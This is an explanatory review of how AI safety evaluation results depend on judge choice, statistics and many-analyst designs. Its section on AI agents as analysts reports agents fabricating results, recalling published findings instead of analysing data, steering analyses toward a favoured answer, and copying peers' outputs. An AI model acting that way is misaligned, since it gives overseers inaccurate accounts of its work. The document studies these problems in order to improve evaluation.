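# Many-analyst and robust-decision designs for claims about AI safety interventions

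## How a safety finding can depend on the way it was measured

Developers of AI systems regularly report that a change has made a system safer, such as an extra round of training, an output filter, new standing instructions or a monitor for misuse. They usually include a number, such as how many fewer harmful requests the system now complies with. Such a statement is an intervention claim. It compares a safety outcome with and without the change and states the size of the difference.

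The measured effect of a safety intervention depends on the AI system, but also on which requests researchers choose, how a person or another model decides which answers count as harmful, and how an analyst turns those labels into an estimate with an error bar. Other competent people could make different choices and get a different estimate from the same system. Two lines of research, both older than modern AI, deal with this problem. In many-analyst studies, independent analysts answer the same question using the same data, to show how much their answers vary. Robust decision methods come from long-range policy planning and help people who have to act while experts still disagree about how the world works.

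### From a list of prompts to a conclusion

In a typical test of a safety intervention, the evaluator (whoever runs the test and reports the result) sends a list of prompts to the model with the intervention and to the model without it. These are the two "arms" of the experiment. A human or automated judge labels each response as harmful or harmless. A metric turns the labels into a rate for each arm, and a statistical analysis estimates the difference between the rates and its uncertainty. The evaluator then writes the conclusion. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined this pipeline from the datasets through the attack software to the judging and found noise and bias at each stage.

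A safety finding depends first on the prompts used in the test. Most common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only 40 or 50 of them, in many cases without recording how they chose them. Some of the requests are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set whose "harmful" items include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activity. A model that answers the other nine helpfully looks unsafe on this test.

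Responses vary too, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the same model may refuse a request under one random seed or temperature (the setting that controls the randomness) and comply under another, so testing only one response per prompt can give a misleading result. Software details also affect results. Beyer and colleagues ran a well-known automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several configurations that a careful researcher might use, and the attack succeeded on between 71% and 85% of the prompts.

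Human judges are expensive, so most evaluators use a language model to judge responses, with instructions that may be only a few lines long. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which studies an added stage of safety training, the judge is told to answer "yes" if a response gives actionable help with the harmful request and "no" if it "refuses, redirects, or stays too vague". The instructions don't define how vague is too vague, so the judge model determines the threshold. Small changes in wording can shift it considerably. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model and the responses fixed and wrote the judge's instructions in twelve ways. The share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment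 doesn't show which wording is most accurate.

Two metrics are common in this field. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts to get harmful output from a model that succeed, according to the judge. Over-refusal is the fraction of harmless requests, such as how to pop a balloon by stabbing it, that the model refuses. Evaluators need both, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. But the two metrics depend on the judge to different degrees. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behaviour, over-refusal results from different judge models correlated at 0.990, while results on harmful compliance for borderline outputs correlated at only 0.356.

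The term "attack success rate" can refer to several different quantities. If a prompt draws out a harmful answer 1% of the time, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attacker who tries it 392 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 from the best of 392 responses and its rival scored 0.31 from a single response. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to estimate. The two scores have different estimands, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which attack is better.

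### An invented example

Suppose a company adds an extra safety-training stage to its chatbot. An evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to the model without the stage and 1,000 to the model with it, collects one response to each, and gives all 2,000 responses to three judges, A, B and C. These are the percentages of responses that each judge labels as harmful compliance:

| Judge | Without extra stage | With extra stage | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
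|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | −10 | 1.9 | −13.8 to −6.2 |
| B | 24% | 18% | −6 | 1.8 | −9.6 to −2.4 |
| C | 12% | 13% | +1 | 1.5 | −1.9 to +3.9 |

An analyst who scored the 2,000 responses with only judge A would report that the new training cut harmful compliance by a third. Using judge B on the same responses, an analyst would report a cut of a quarter. With judge C, the estimate is a slight increase, but there is no detectable effect. All three analysts could be honest and competent.

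### What the error bar covers

The standard errors in the table describe sampling error, the variation due to which requests and responses happened to be in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. A rate p measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of a difference between two arms is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For judge A, the difference has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80/1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

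The formula assumes that the two arms are separate samples. If both versions of the model receive the same requests, Miller recommends comparing them request by request, which usually makes the error smaller. If many requests are near-copies, the formula understates the error. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gave. The error bar also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards institute NIST distinguishes a model's performance on a test's fixed questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimating the second requires a wider interval, which is the kind used in the table.

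A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats a z-score of 1 as very weak evidence and a z-score above 5 as beyond doubt. In absolute value, the z-scores are 5.2 for judge A, 3.3 for judge B and 0.7 for judge C. So the same responses can produce a finding beyond doubt or no finding, depending on which judge labelled them.

None of the three error bars includes the uncertainty from the choice of judge. The estimates −10, −6 and +1 have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, roughly three times the typical standard error, although 5.6 is itself a rough figure because there are only three judges. A bigger test would not help much. With 10,000 requests per arm, the standard errors would fall to about half a point, but if the judges went on labelling as before, their estimates would barely change, and each analyst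 would be more certain of a different answer. The company needs to learn more about the judges, for instance by having people label a sample of responses from each arm.

Beyer and colleagues found a case in which the measured safety gap between two models depended on whether an automated judge or humans labeled the responses. OpenAI researchers had compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Reading the counts off a published chart, Beyer and colleagues estimated that the automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. With human labels from the same work, the figures were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, a gap that chance would produce more than a third of the time. The automated judge's score was 11 points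 below the human one for Claude, but less than 5 points below it for o1. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's overall conclusion still stands, because it also rests on larger internal tests.

Some effects are large enough to show up whichever method is used. The same paper concedes that a small, noisy test can reveal a large improvement, and that research on image generation advanced quickly with metrics that people criticised throughout. In Zhang's experiment, the safest and least safe of six models kept their ranks almost regardless of the wording, and mostly the models in between swapped places. The choice of method matters most when the effect is about as large as the gap between methods, and an improvement of six or ten points is well within that range.

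### Researcher degrees of freedom

Choosing the judge is an example of what methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many decisions about a study's design, conduct and analysis that the research question does not settle. Automated judges also sometimes return an answer that the software cannot read (4.6% of the time in Zhang's experiment), and the analyst in the example can drop the responses being judged, count them as harmless or run the judge again. The analyst can then describe the fall as ten points or as a third, and can report it for all the requests or only for the categories in which the training seemed to work.

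*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that this kind of freedom raises the rate of false findings far above the 5% that researchers nominally accept. This can happen even when an analyst runs only one analysis and chooses it in good faith, because an analyst who has looked at the data might have chosen a different analysis had the data looked different. Committing to a plan in advance removes that danger, but it does not make the plan the only reasonable one. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) notes that the same dataset can be analysed in "different justifiable ways". If the company in the example had named judge A before the test began, nobody could accuse it of picking the most flattering result, but judges B and C would still disagree with judge A just as much.

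### Three meanings of "robust"

The word "robust" is used throughout this subject with at least three meanings. Woodward (2006) warned in *Some varieties of robustness* that people who don't distinguish such meanings apply arguments for one kind of robustness to cases where those arguments do not hold.

Beyer and colleagues call a model more robust when it is harder for an attacker to make it break its developer's guidelines. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of "harder" and in practice ranks models against whatever attacks exist.

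A robust finding stays the same when the method changes. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) traces this idea to the philosopher William Wimsatt, who required the methods to be at least partly independent. Wimsatt warned that without this independence, agreement gives only "illusory robustness". If judges A and B were two versions of one language model, their agreement that the extra training works would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

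A robust decision has acceptable results whichever competing view is correct, so no one has to find out which one is.

These properties don't always occur together. In the example, the extra stage may well have made the model more robust, but the finding that it did so is not robust, because it disappears when judge C is used. Using the stage could still be a robust decision if it is inexpensive and causes few needless refusals.

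### Measurement choices and conditions of use

A finding can change because the method changed or because the circumstances did, and the two cases call for different responses. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to distinguish them. They define the estimand by what counts as a harmful response, the range of harmful goals attackers might have, and the conditions under which attackers work. They treat the judge as an imperfect instrument for applying the definition of a harmful response, not as part of the estimand.

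The judge and the software that reads its answers are therefore measurement choices, and changing them does not change the intervention's effect. In the example, the extra training had already affected the 2,000 responses before any judge saw them, so at most one of the three estimates can be exactly right for any one definition of harm. A condition of use, by contrast, is a setting in which the intervention may actually work better or worse, such as another language, another base model or a deployment where users can try the same request many times. If the training worked well in English and badly in Chinese, both results could be correct, and averaging them would hide the poor result from Chinese-speaking users.

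An apparent difference in models' behaviour can come from the judge, which may be worse at reading some kinds of response. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that models respond differently to the same harmful request depending on its language and form, but a judge that misreads Chinese could have produced the same result. To check this, a judge from a different company re-scored 250 of the responses and found 19 unsafe, compared with the original judge's 21. A person who could not see the judge's labels also marked 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The person and the judge agreed closely, and about equally well across the forms, so a real difference in the models' behaviour is the better explanation.

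Some choices can be either a condition of use or a fault in the measurement. Temperature is a condition of use if customers can set it themselves. If the company fixes it at one value and the evaluator tests at another for convenience, the mismatch is a fault in the measurement. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of automated judges for Chinese-language safety tests, states more generally that a judge's score "is not a property of the target model alone" and also reflects the judge's template, the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the rule for disputed outputs.

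Should the company with the extra training stage have to show an improvement under judge C as well as A and B before anyone accepts its claim, and under which other metrics and models? If the judges continue to disagree, how should the company combine −10, −6 and +1 to reach a decision? And if regulators or customers require every judge to agree, how many interventions that do make models safer will they reject?

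## What happens when many analysts study the same data

Psychologists, sociologists and finance researchers have run the best-known many-analyst studies, with human volunteers as the analysts. In 2026 several groups ran such studies with AI agents, meaning language models that write and run their own analysis code.

### The design, step by step

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The organisers built one dataset for everyone, covering 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees those players had met during their careers. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs. The organisers then recruited analysts through social media and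 word of mouth, and asked each team's leader in advance how likely the effect seemed.

Each team chose its own method and worked independently. The organisers circulated descriptions of the methods for comment without the results, so that nobody could prefer an analysis because of its answer. On average, about five other teams commented on each approach and rated its suitability. The teams could then revise their analyses before submitting a final report. They saw one another's results only after submitting it, and then debated them by email. Finally, analysts who knew a technique well checked the reports that used it for seven specific statistical problems.

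Later studies vary the details, but analysts still work independently on the same question and data, and their results are compared at the end. Peer rating lets the organisers check whether the odd results come from the poor analyses. Sharing the data matters most, because two laboratories that collect separate samples will get different answers partly by chance. When everyone uses the same sample, sampling error shifts all the estimates in much the same direction, so the remaining differences come mostly from what the analysts did.

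### Four studies with human analysts

Twenty-nine teams, totalling 61 analysts, completed the soccer study. Twenty found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and nine found no significant relationship. The organisers expressed each result as an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

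Most of the estimates were closer together than that range suggests. Of the 29, 24 lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the two highest had very wide confidence intervals. The team that reported 2.93 had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was one of the nine without a significant result. Another team reported only 1.03, but its interval was narrow enough for the result to be significant. The teams used different statistical models and different ways of accounting for the same players and referees appearing many times in the data. They also chose 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height.

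In a larger study on a more contested subject, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The results ranged from large negative to large positive effects, although Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Breznau and colleagues recorded every step of each team's work and expected the recorded choices to explain most of the spread, but the choices explained very little of it. The pattern also appears outside survey research. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested nine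 hypotheses on one set of brain images, and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) named this kind of variation in *Nonstandard Errors*. In their study, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about market quality on the same data. Gao and Xiao (2026), who later copied the design with AI agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that the original project involved 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

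A nonstandard error measures how much an estimate varies across analysts who use the same sample, whereas a standard error measures how much it varies across samples. If K teams report estimates b₁ to b_K with mean b̄, the nonstandard error can be measured as the standard deviation across teams, √(Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²/(K − 1)), or as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, which a few extreme results barely affect. In the finance study, the nonstandard errors were of the same order as the individual teams' standard errors. If the two are equal and independent, the total uncertainty about a result is √2, or about 1.4, times a single team's standard error.

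The 5.6-point spread between judges A, B and C in the invented example is like a nonstandard error, with judges in place of analysts. More data does not remove a nonstandard error either, because a bigger sample gives analysts no reason to choose the same method.

Each of these projects used one dataset, and the organisers may have picked subjects on which analysts were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, which Balazs Aczel and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, addresses this problem by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

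The reanalysts first ran as many analyses as they liked and stated whether the data supported the published claim. They then produced a single statistic, following instructions such as which cases to exclude, so that the organisers could compare its size with the original. The comparison used Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. Of the reanalyses with a usable effect size, 34% came within 0.05 of the original value and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions matched the original more often than effect sizes did. The reanalysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an inconclusive result 24% of the time, and found the opposite effect 2% of the time.

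Agreement among all the analysts of a study was much rarer. All the reanalysts supported the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims, though a majority did for 80. Every new estimate fell within 0.05 of the original effect size in just 5 of the 95 studies where the original size was known. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues cannot tell whether the original authors leaned towards large effects or the reanalysts towards small ones.

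In their results, nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational studies, probably because an experiment leaves the analyst fewer decisions. This is somewhat encouraging for tests of safety interventions, because comparing a model with and without extra safety training is an experiment. But the reanalysts worked with data that the original researchers had already collected and coded, while a safety evaluator still has to choose the judge that produces the data.

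The reanalysts in this project had the original papers, which may have biased some towards the original method and others towards trying something new. Five people per dataset are also too few to show the full range of reasonable analyses.

### Agreeing on the conclusion and disagreeing on the size

Reanalyses matched the original conclusion more often (74%) than they matched the size of the original estimate (34%), because a conclusion depends only on which side of a threshold the estimate falls.

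Suppose that analysts' estimates of an effect follow a bell curve centred on d = 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. An estimate is then significantly positive if it exceeds 0.196. About 91% of the analysts will report a significant effect, although only 26% will be within 0.05 of the central value. If the curve were centred on 0.20 instead, with the same spread and standard errors, only 51% would report a significant effect. Differences in method that rarely change the conclusion when the effect is large can therefore determine it when the effect is small.

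The significance threshold can also make teams disagree when their estimates are the same. Two teams in the soccer study each estimated an odds ratio of 1.28. One had an interval from 1.04 to 1.57 and reported a significant effect, while the other had an interval from 0.77 to 2.13 and did not. A count of how many analysts "found the effect" would record this as a disagreement.

Whether analysts need to agree on the size of an effect or only its direction depends on the decision. In the invented example, judges A and B agree that the extra training stage reduces harmful compliance, but A estimates a reduction of ten points and B estimates six. Judge C's estimate of +1 differs from theirs in both direction and size. A customer choosing between the two versions of the chatbot may need to know only the direction. The company also needs to know the size, because it must weigh the benefit against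 the cost of the training and any needless refusals.

### Expertise, quality and prior belief

Breznau and colleagues describe two obvious explanations for the spread in results. Less competent analysts may make worse choices, or analysts may knowingly or unknowingly favour the answer they already believe.

The evidence for the first explanation is weak. Silberzahn's group sorted the teams in the soccer study by their qualifications, teaching and publications in statistics. Of the nine more expert teams, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the rest, and the estimates varied about as much within each group. Teams whose methods their peers rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for teams rated lower. In the *Nature* project, the pattern of results did not change with the reanalysts' own ratings of their expertise, and conclusions held up slightly more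 often in analyses that reviewers rated as medium quality than in those they rated as high quality. Most of the volunteers in these studies had considerable training, so the results provide little evidence about novices, but they suggest that an organisation cannot eliminate the spread in results by hiring better statisticians.

The evidence is mixed on whether analysts' prior beliefs influence their results. Before the soccer analysis began, the team leaders' expectations had a correlation of 0.14 (95% interval −0.25 to 0.49) with the estimates their teams eventually reported. By the time they submitted their final reports, the correlation was 0.43. Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that the analysts had mostly changed their minds to fit their results. However, with 29 teams, the interval for the initial correlation is also consistent with a moderate influence of prior beliefs.

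On immigration, analysts' beliefs do seem to have affected their results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports figures for 42 human teams with a declared position on immigration. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it increases support for the welfare state, and teams against it tended to find the reverse. For the same one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two camps' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

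The two findings may be compatible. The soccer analysts forecast the answer to a question in which few of them had a stake, while a position on immigration is a political commitment. The soccer teams also knew that other analysts would see their work, and they did not need a significant result to publish. A developer that analyses its own safety intervention has a stake in the answer, and often no one outside reads its code, so the immigration study is probably the closer comparison.

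### AI agents as analysts

Recruiting dozens of teams takes months or years, so many-analyst studies are rare. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the people with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, ran it and wrote a report without human help. All the agents had the same estimand, so they could not disagree merely because they had set out to estimate different quantities.

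Bertran's group used three datasets. The first was the soccer data, and the second came from a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to finish a task. The third came from American election surveys and concerned television news and the link between people's ideology and their policy positions. The researchers crossed the datasets with four language models and five "personas", instructions that set the analyst's attitude. Three personas told the analyst to be neutral, to doubt the hypothesis or to believe it. The fourth told it to search for the most favourable analysis it could defend. The fifth gave the same instruction in stronger terms and also told it to leave the purpose of the exercise out of its report.

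A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. The researchers included this step because, in early trials, some agents had written confident reports about results they had made up, and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected between 21% and 23% of runs from the neutral, doubting and believing personas, but 53% and 57% from the two personas that were searching for support.

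The runs that passed the audit still disagreed, and in the election data they differed even on the direction of the effect. The share of runs that reported the hypothesis as supported was higher under the most insistent persona than under the doubting one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the data from METR's trial. Most of this difference came from the instructions to search, since the doubting and believing personas differed only modestly. The audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

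One weakness of the audit is that the auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under audit. It rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have produced the best analyses of the four, or the auditor may have been more likely to accept work that resembled its own.

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief can steer an agent's analysis even when the agent isn't told to look for support. They gave each agent a short paragraph of opinion, such as one for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents given opposing opinions got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew over the later rounds, and grew again when they chose which model to report. On the immigration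 question, the final gap was 72% as large as the one between human teams. Part of it remained after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes, so the agents' choices alone could produce a gap.

The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple model and got small negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took its estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the one with the pro-immigration belief attributed its estimate to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them next. Either step would look normal in a published paper.

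Belief alone had more influence here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. One likely reason is that the search was longer, and an agent with 100 results to choose from has more room to favour the one it expects. This is a guess, because the two groups also used different models, questions and measures of disagreement.

A careful reader of the final reports would have missed most of the steering. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, who did not know an AI had done the work, examined 40 of the analyses, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them. These reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, which is a further sign that sound analyses are hard to tell from unsound ones.

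### A few decisive choices, and convergence by imitation

The agents in these two experiments worked alone. Gao and Xiao tested whether AI analysts would settle on one best method if they could read criticism and see other agents' work. In a pilot study, they gave 150 agents every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, in three stages modeled on the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues. They first worked independently, then revised their reports after two other agents reviewed them in writing, and revised again after reading the five top-rated reports. The researchers sealed each agent in its own container because agents in trial runs without containers had found and copied one another's output.

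The agents disagreed widely in the first stage, and for some hypotheses one choice accounted for almost all of the disagreement. The table gives interquartile ranges in percent per year. (A bid–ask spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell.)

| What may have changed | Range across all agents | Most influential choice | Range among agents who made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
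| Trading volume | 10.69 | Counting dollars or shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | Type of measure | 1.35 to 2.59, apart from six agents with a rare measure |
| Realised bid–ask spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Type of measure, and whether to ignore its sign | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 0.005 to 0.12 |
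| Quoted bid–ask spread | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 0.003 to 0.11 |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that measured it in dollars found that it rose about 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found that it fell about 4.6%. Both can be true if the share price rose. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so no one reading a single report would have suspected a problem. A more technical choice had a similar effect on estimates of market efficiency. Some agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, the degree to which one price change predicts the next. The median estimate was +1.6% a year among those that ignored the sign of the correlation and −0.6% among those that kept it.

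The agents used a narrower set of methods than the human teams did. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend by ordinary least squares. In the human study, 58% of teams worked with relative changes, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao concede that their instructions may have nudged the agents towards trends. The two studies used different data, so this comparison covers only the methods used, not the size of the spread in results.

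The agents' choice of measure also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation, while all of those that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 chose the variance ratio. The researchers repeated the first stage with 35 agents that ran on OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. As a result, the interquartile range for volume was 1.7, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents, so someone who had used only the OpenAI agents would have thought the question was nearly settled.

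Peer review did not make the agents' estimates converge. After reading their reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

The top-rated reports had a much stronger effect. Within the groups of agents that converged on a type of measure, the interquartile range shrank by 80% to 99%. The spread across all agents did not always shrink, because it still mixed different types of measure. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument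 for one of the measures, most of the agents that switched should have switched in the same direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents agreed "on whom to copy rather than on what is correct".

When a panel of evaluators discusses its results, the final level of agreement does not show how the members reached it. The panel can guard against imitation by recording each member's estimate before the discussion and asking anyone who changes theirs to give a reason.

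### What this means for evaluators who use AI analysts

The most obvious advantage of AI analysts is their low cost. Gao and Xiao's whole pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a run cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. For a few hundred dollars, the company in the invented example could have 100 agents analyse its 2,000 labelled responses and publish all their estimates instead of a single number.

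Such a set covers only the choices the agents are free to make. If the company gives them only judge A's labels, the agents may differ over how to handle unreadable verdicts or near-duplicate requests, but their estimates will probably cluster around −10. The cluster would look like strong support for a ten-point reduction, but it would contain no information about judges B and C. The agents need the labels from all three judges, or the raw responses and the freedom to choose a judge, before the spread of their estimates can reflect the largest source of doubt.

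Running more copies of one model does not remove the habits they share. A thousand copies would give a very precise estimate of what that model tends to do, but their agreement would be close to Wimsatt's illusory robustness. Using agents from several companies is better, as the results on trading volume show. Even a mixed group can miss a whole approach that human analysts would consider normal, so it makes sense to ask a few people in the field which methods they would have used and check whether any agent tried them.

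AI analysts are easy to steer with a prompt, and this is harder to deal with because the party that commissions the analysis usually writes the prompt. Without explicitly asking for a favourable result, a developer might describe the new training stage as a proven success and ask the agent to confirm the benefit, or run the analysis twenty times and keep the best report. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish the exact prompts and the results of alternative analyses. Miao and colleagues point out that agents, unlike people, can keep a log of every model they fitted and discarded. An outside evaluator with the prompts, data and logs could rerun the agents with a neutral prompt and a sceptical one to see how much the estimate changes.

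None of these experiments used data from a test of a safety intervention. The agents also ran on models from 2025 and early 2026, which are no longer the strongest available. But when Gao and Xiao later used newer systems from two companies to assess ten published papers, the systems' overall verdicts still differed on four.

AI analysts can also test an analysis plan before anyone relies on it. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the human teams in the soccer study and let them make any decisions it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the gaps in the description hardly mattered. A safety evaluator could do the same with data from a small trial run. If agents following the plan still get widely different answers, the evaluator can use their logs to find the decisions the plan left open and settle them before the main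 test begins.

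## Telling mistakes and different questions from real disagreement

Two evaluators may report different results for several reasons, each with its own remedy. One of them may have made a mistake, such as running software that cuts answers off too early. They may have estimated different quantities, in which case both can be right. They may have used different but acceptable methods to estimate the same quantity. Or the results may differ by chance, because the evaluators drew different prompts or the model happened to answer differently.

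| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The evaluator would withdraw the result after learning its cause | Fix it and run the test again |
| Different estimand | Both evaluators stand by their results, and both can be right | State the question that each one answered |
| Defensible difference of method | Both stand by their results, but at most one can be exactly right | Report the spread |
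| Chance | The gap tends to shrink as the data grow | Collect more data |

In the invented example, judge A's labels give an effect of −10 points for the extra safety training, and judge C's give +1. Chance is unlikely to explain this 11-point gap. Its standard error would be √(1.9² + 1.5²), or about 2.4 points, even if the judges had labelled separate samples, and they labelled the same 2,000 responses. Judge C's software might instead be recording unreadable verdicts as harmless. Judge C's instructions might count only complete, usable help as harmful, while judge A's count any help at all. Or the two judges might share a definition but draw the line in different places when a response is vague.

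The four-point gap between A and B is harder to classify. If the judges had rated separate samples, its standard error would be about 2.6 points, and chance could easily produce it. But judge A could have flagged every response that B flagged, plus 60 more from the model without the extra stage and 20 more from the model with it. Those counts would fit the published percentages and give the gap a standard error of 0.9 points. The company needs each judge's label for each response to tell whether chance could easily explain the gap.

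Recruiting more judges or analysts does not remove chance error, because they all work on the same responses. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) gives the extreme case of infinitely many teams running an identical analysis of one dataset. They would all report the same number, and it would be as uncertain as one team's.

### Three institutes test one model

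In 2024 several governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members test advanced AI systems. The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn about testing methods, so its reports describe the members' disagreements in unusual detail.

In a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described in November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9%, several points below the others. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted final answers and to limits on how much the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8%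 for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

The 89.9% was a mistake, so it would be wrong to average it with the other scores or to report it as one end of a range. It would have looked plausible on its own, but the institutes investigated it because two other teams had higher scores. Comparing scores in this way can miss an error that every team shares. If all three had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on a wrong score.

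The remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US might be due to chance. If the margins the institutes published, 0.6 and 0.5 points, are standard errors, the gap is about twice its own standard error. The US and Singapore teams had also used the same eight worked examples, which may be why their results were closer to each other than to the UK's.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, so the differences in their scores did not come from mistakes. The score is F1, which combines how many of the model's answers are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds. The UK institute gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US institute had the model reason step by step, spent extra time tuning its instructions to this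 test, and got 82.7.

Whether these scores differ in method or in estimand depends on what the institutes wanted to know. If they all wanted to know how well the model reads, three defensible methods gave answers more than nine points apart, and the range is the result to report. But the US institute may have wanted to know how well the model can do with careful prompting, while the UK institute wanted to know how well it does with a plain request. If so, they were asking different questions, and both scores can be correct. The network reports that showing a distribution of scores across prompting strategies gave its members a fuller picture of the model.

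### Human and automated judges in ten languages

The second exercise compared automated judges with people. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages on privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards). A third model judged the responses, and people from the participating institutes also labelled them.

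The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%). Most often, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the annotator thought the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

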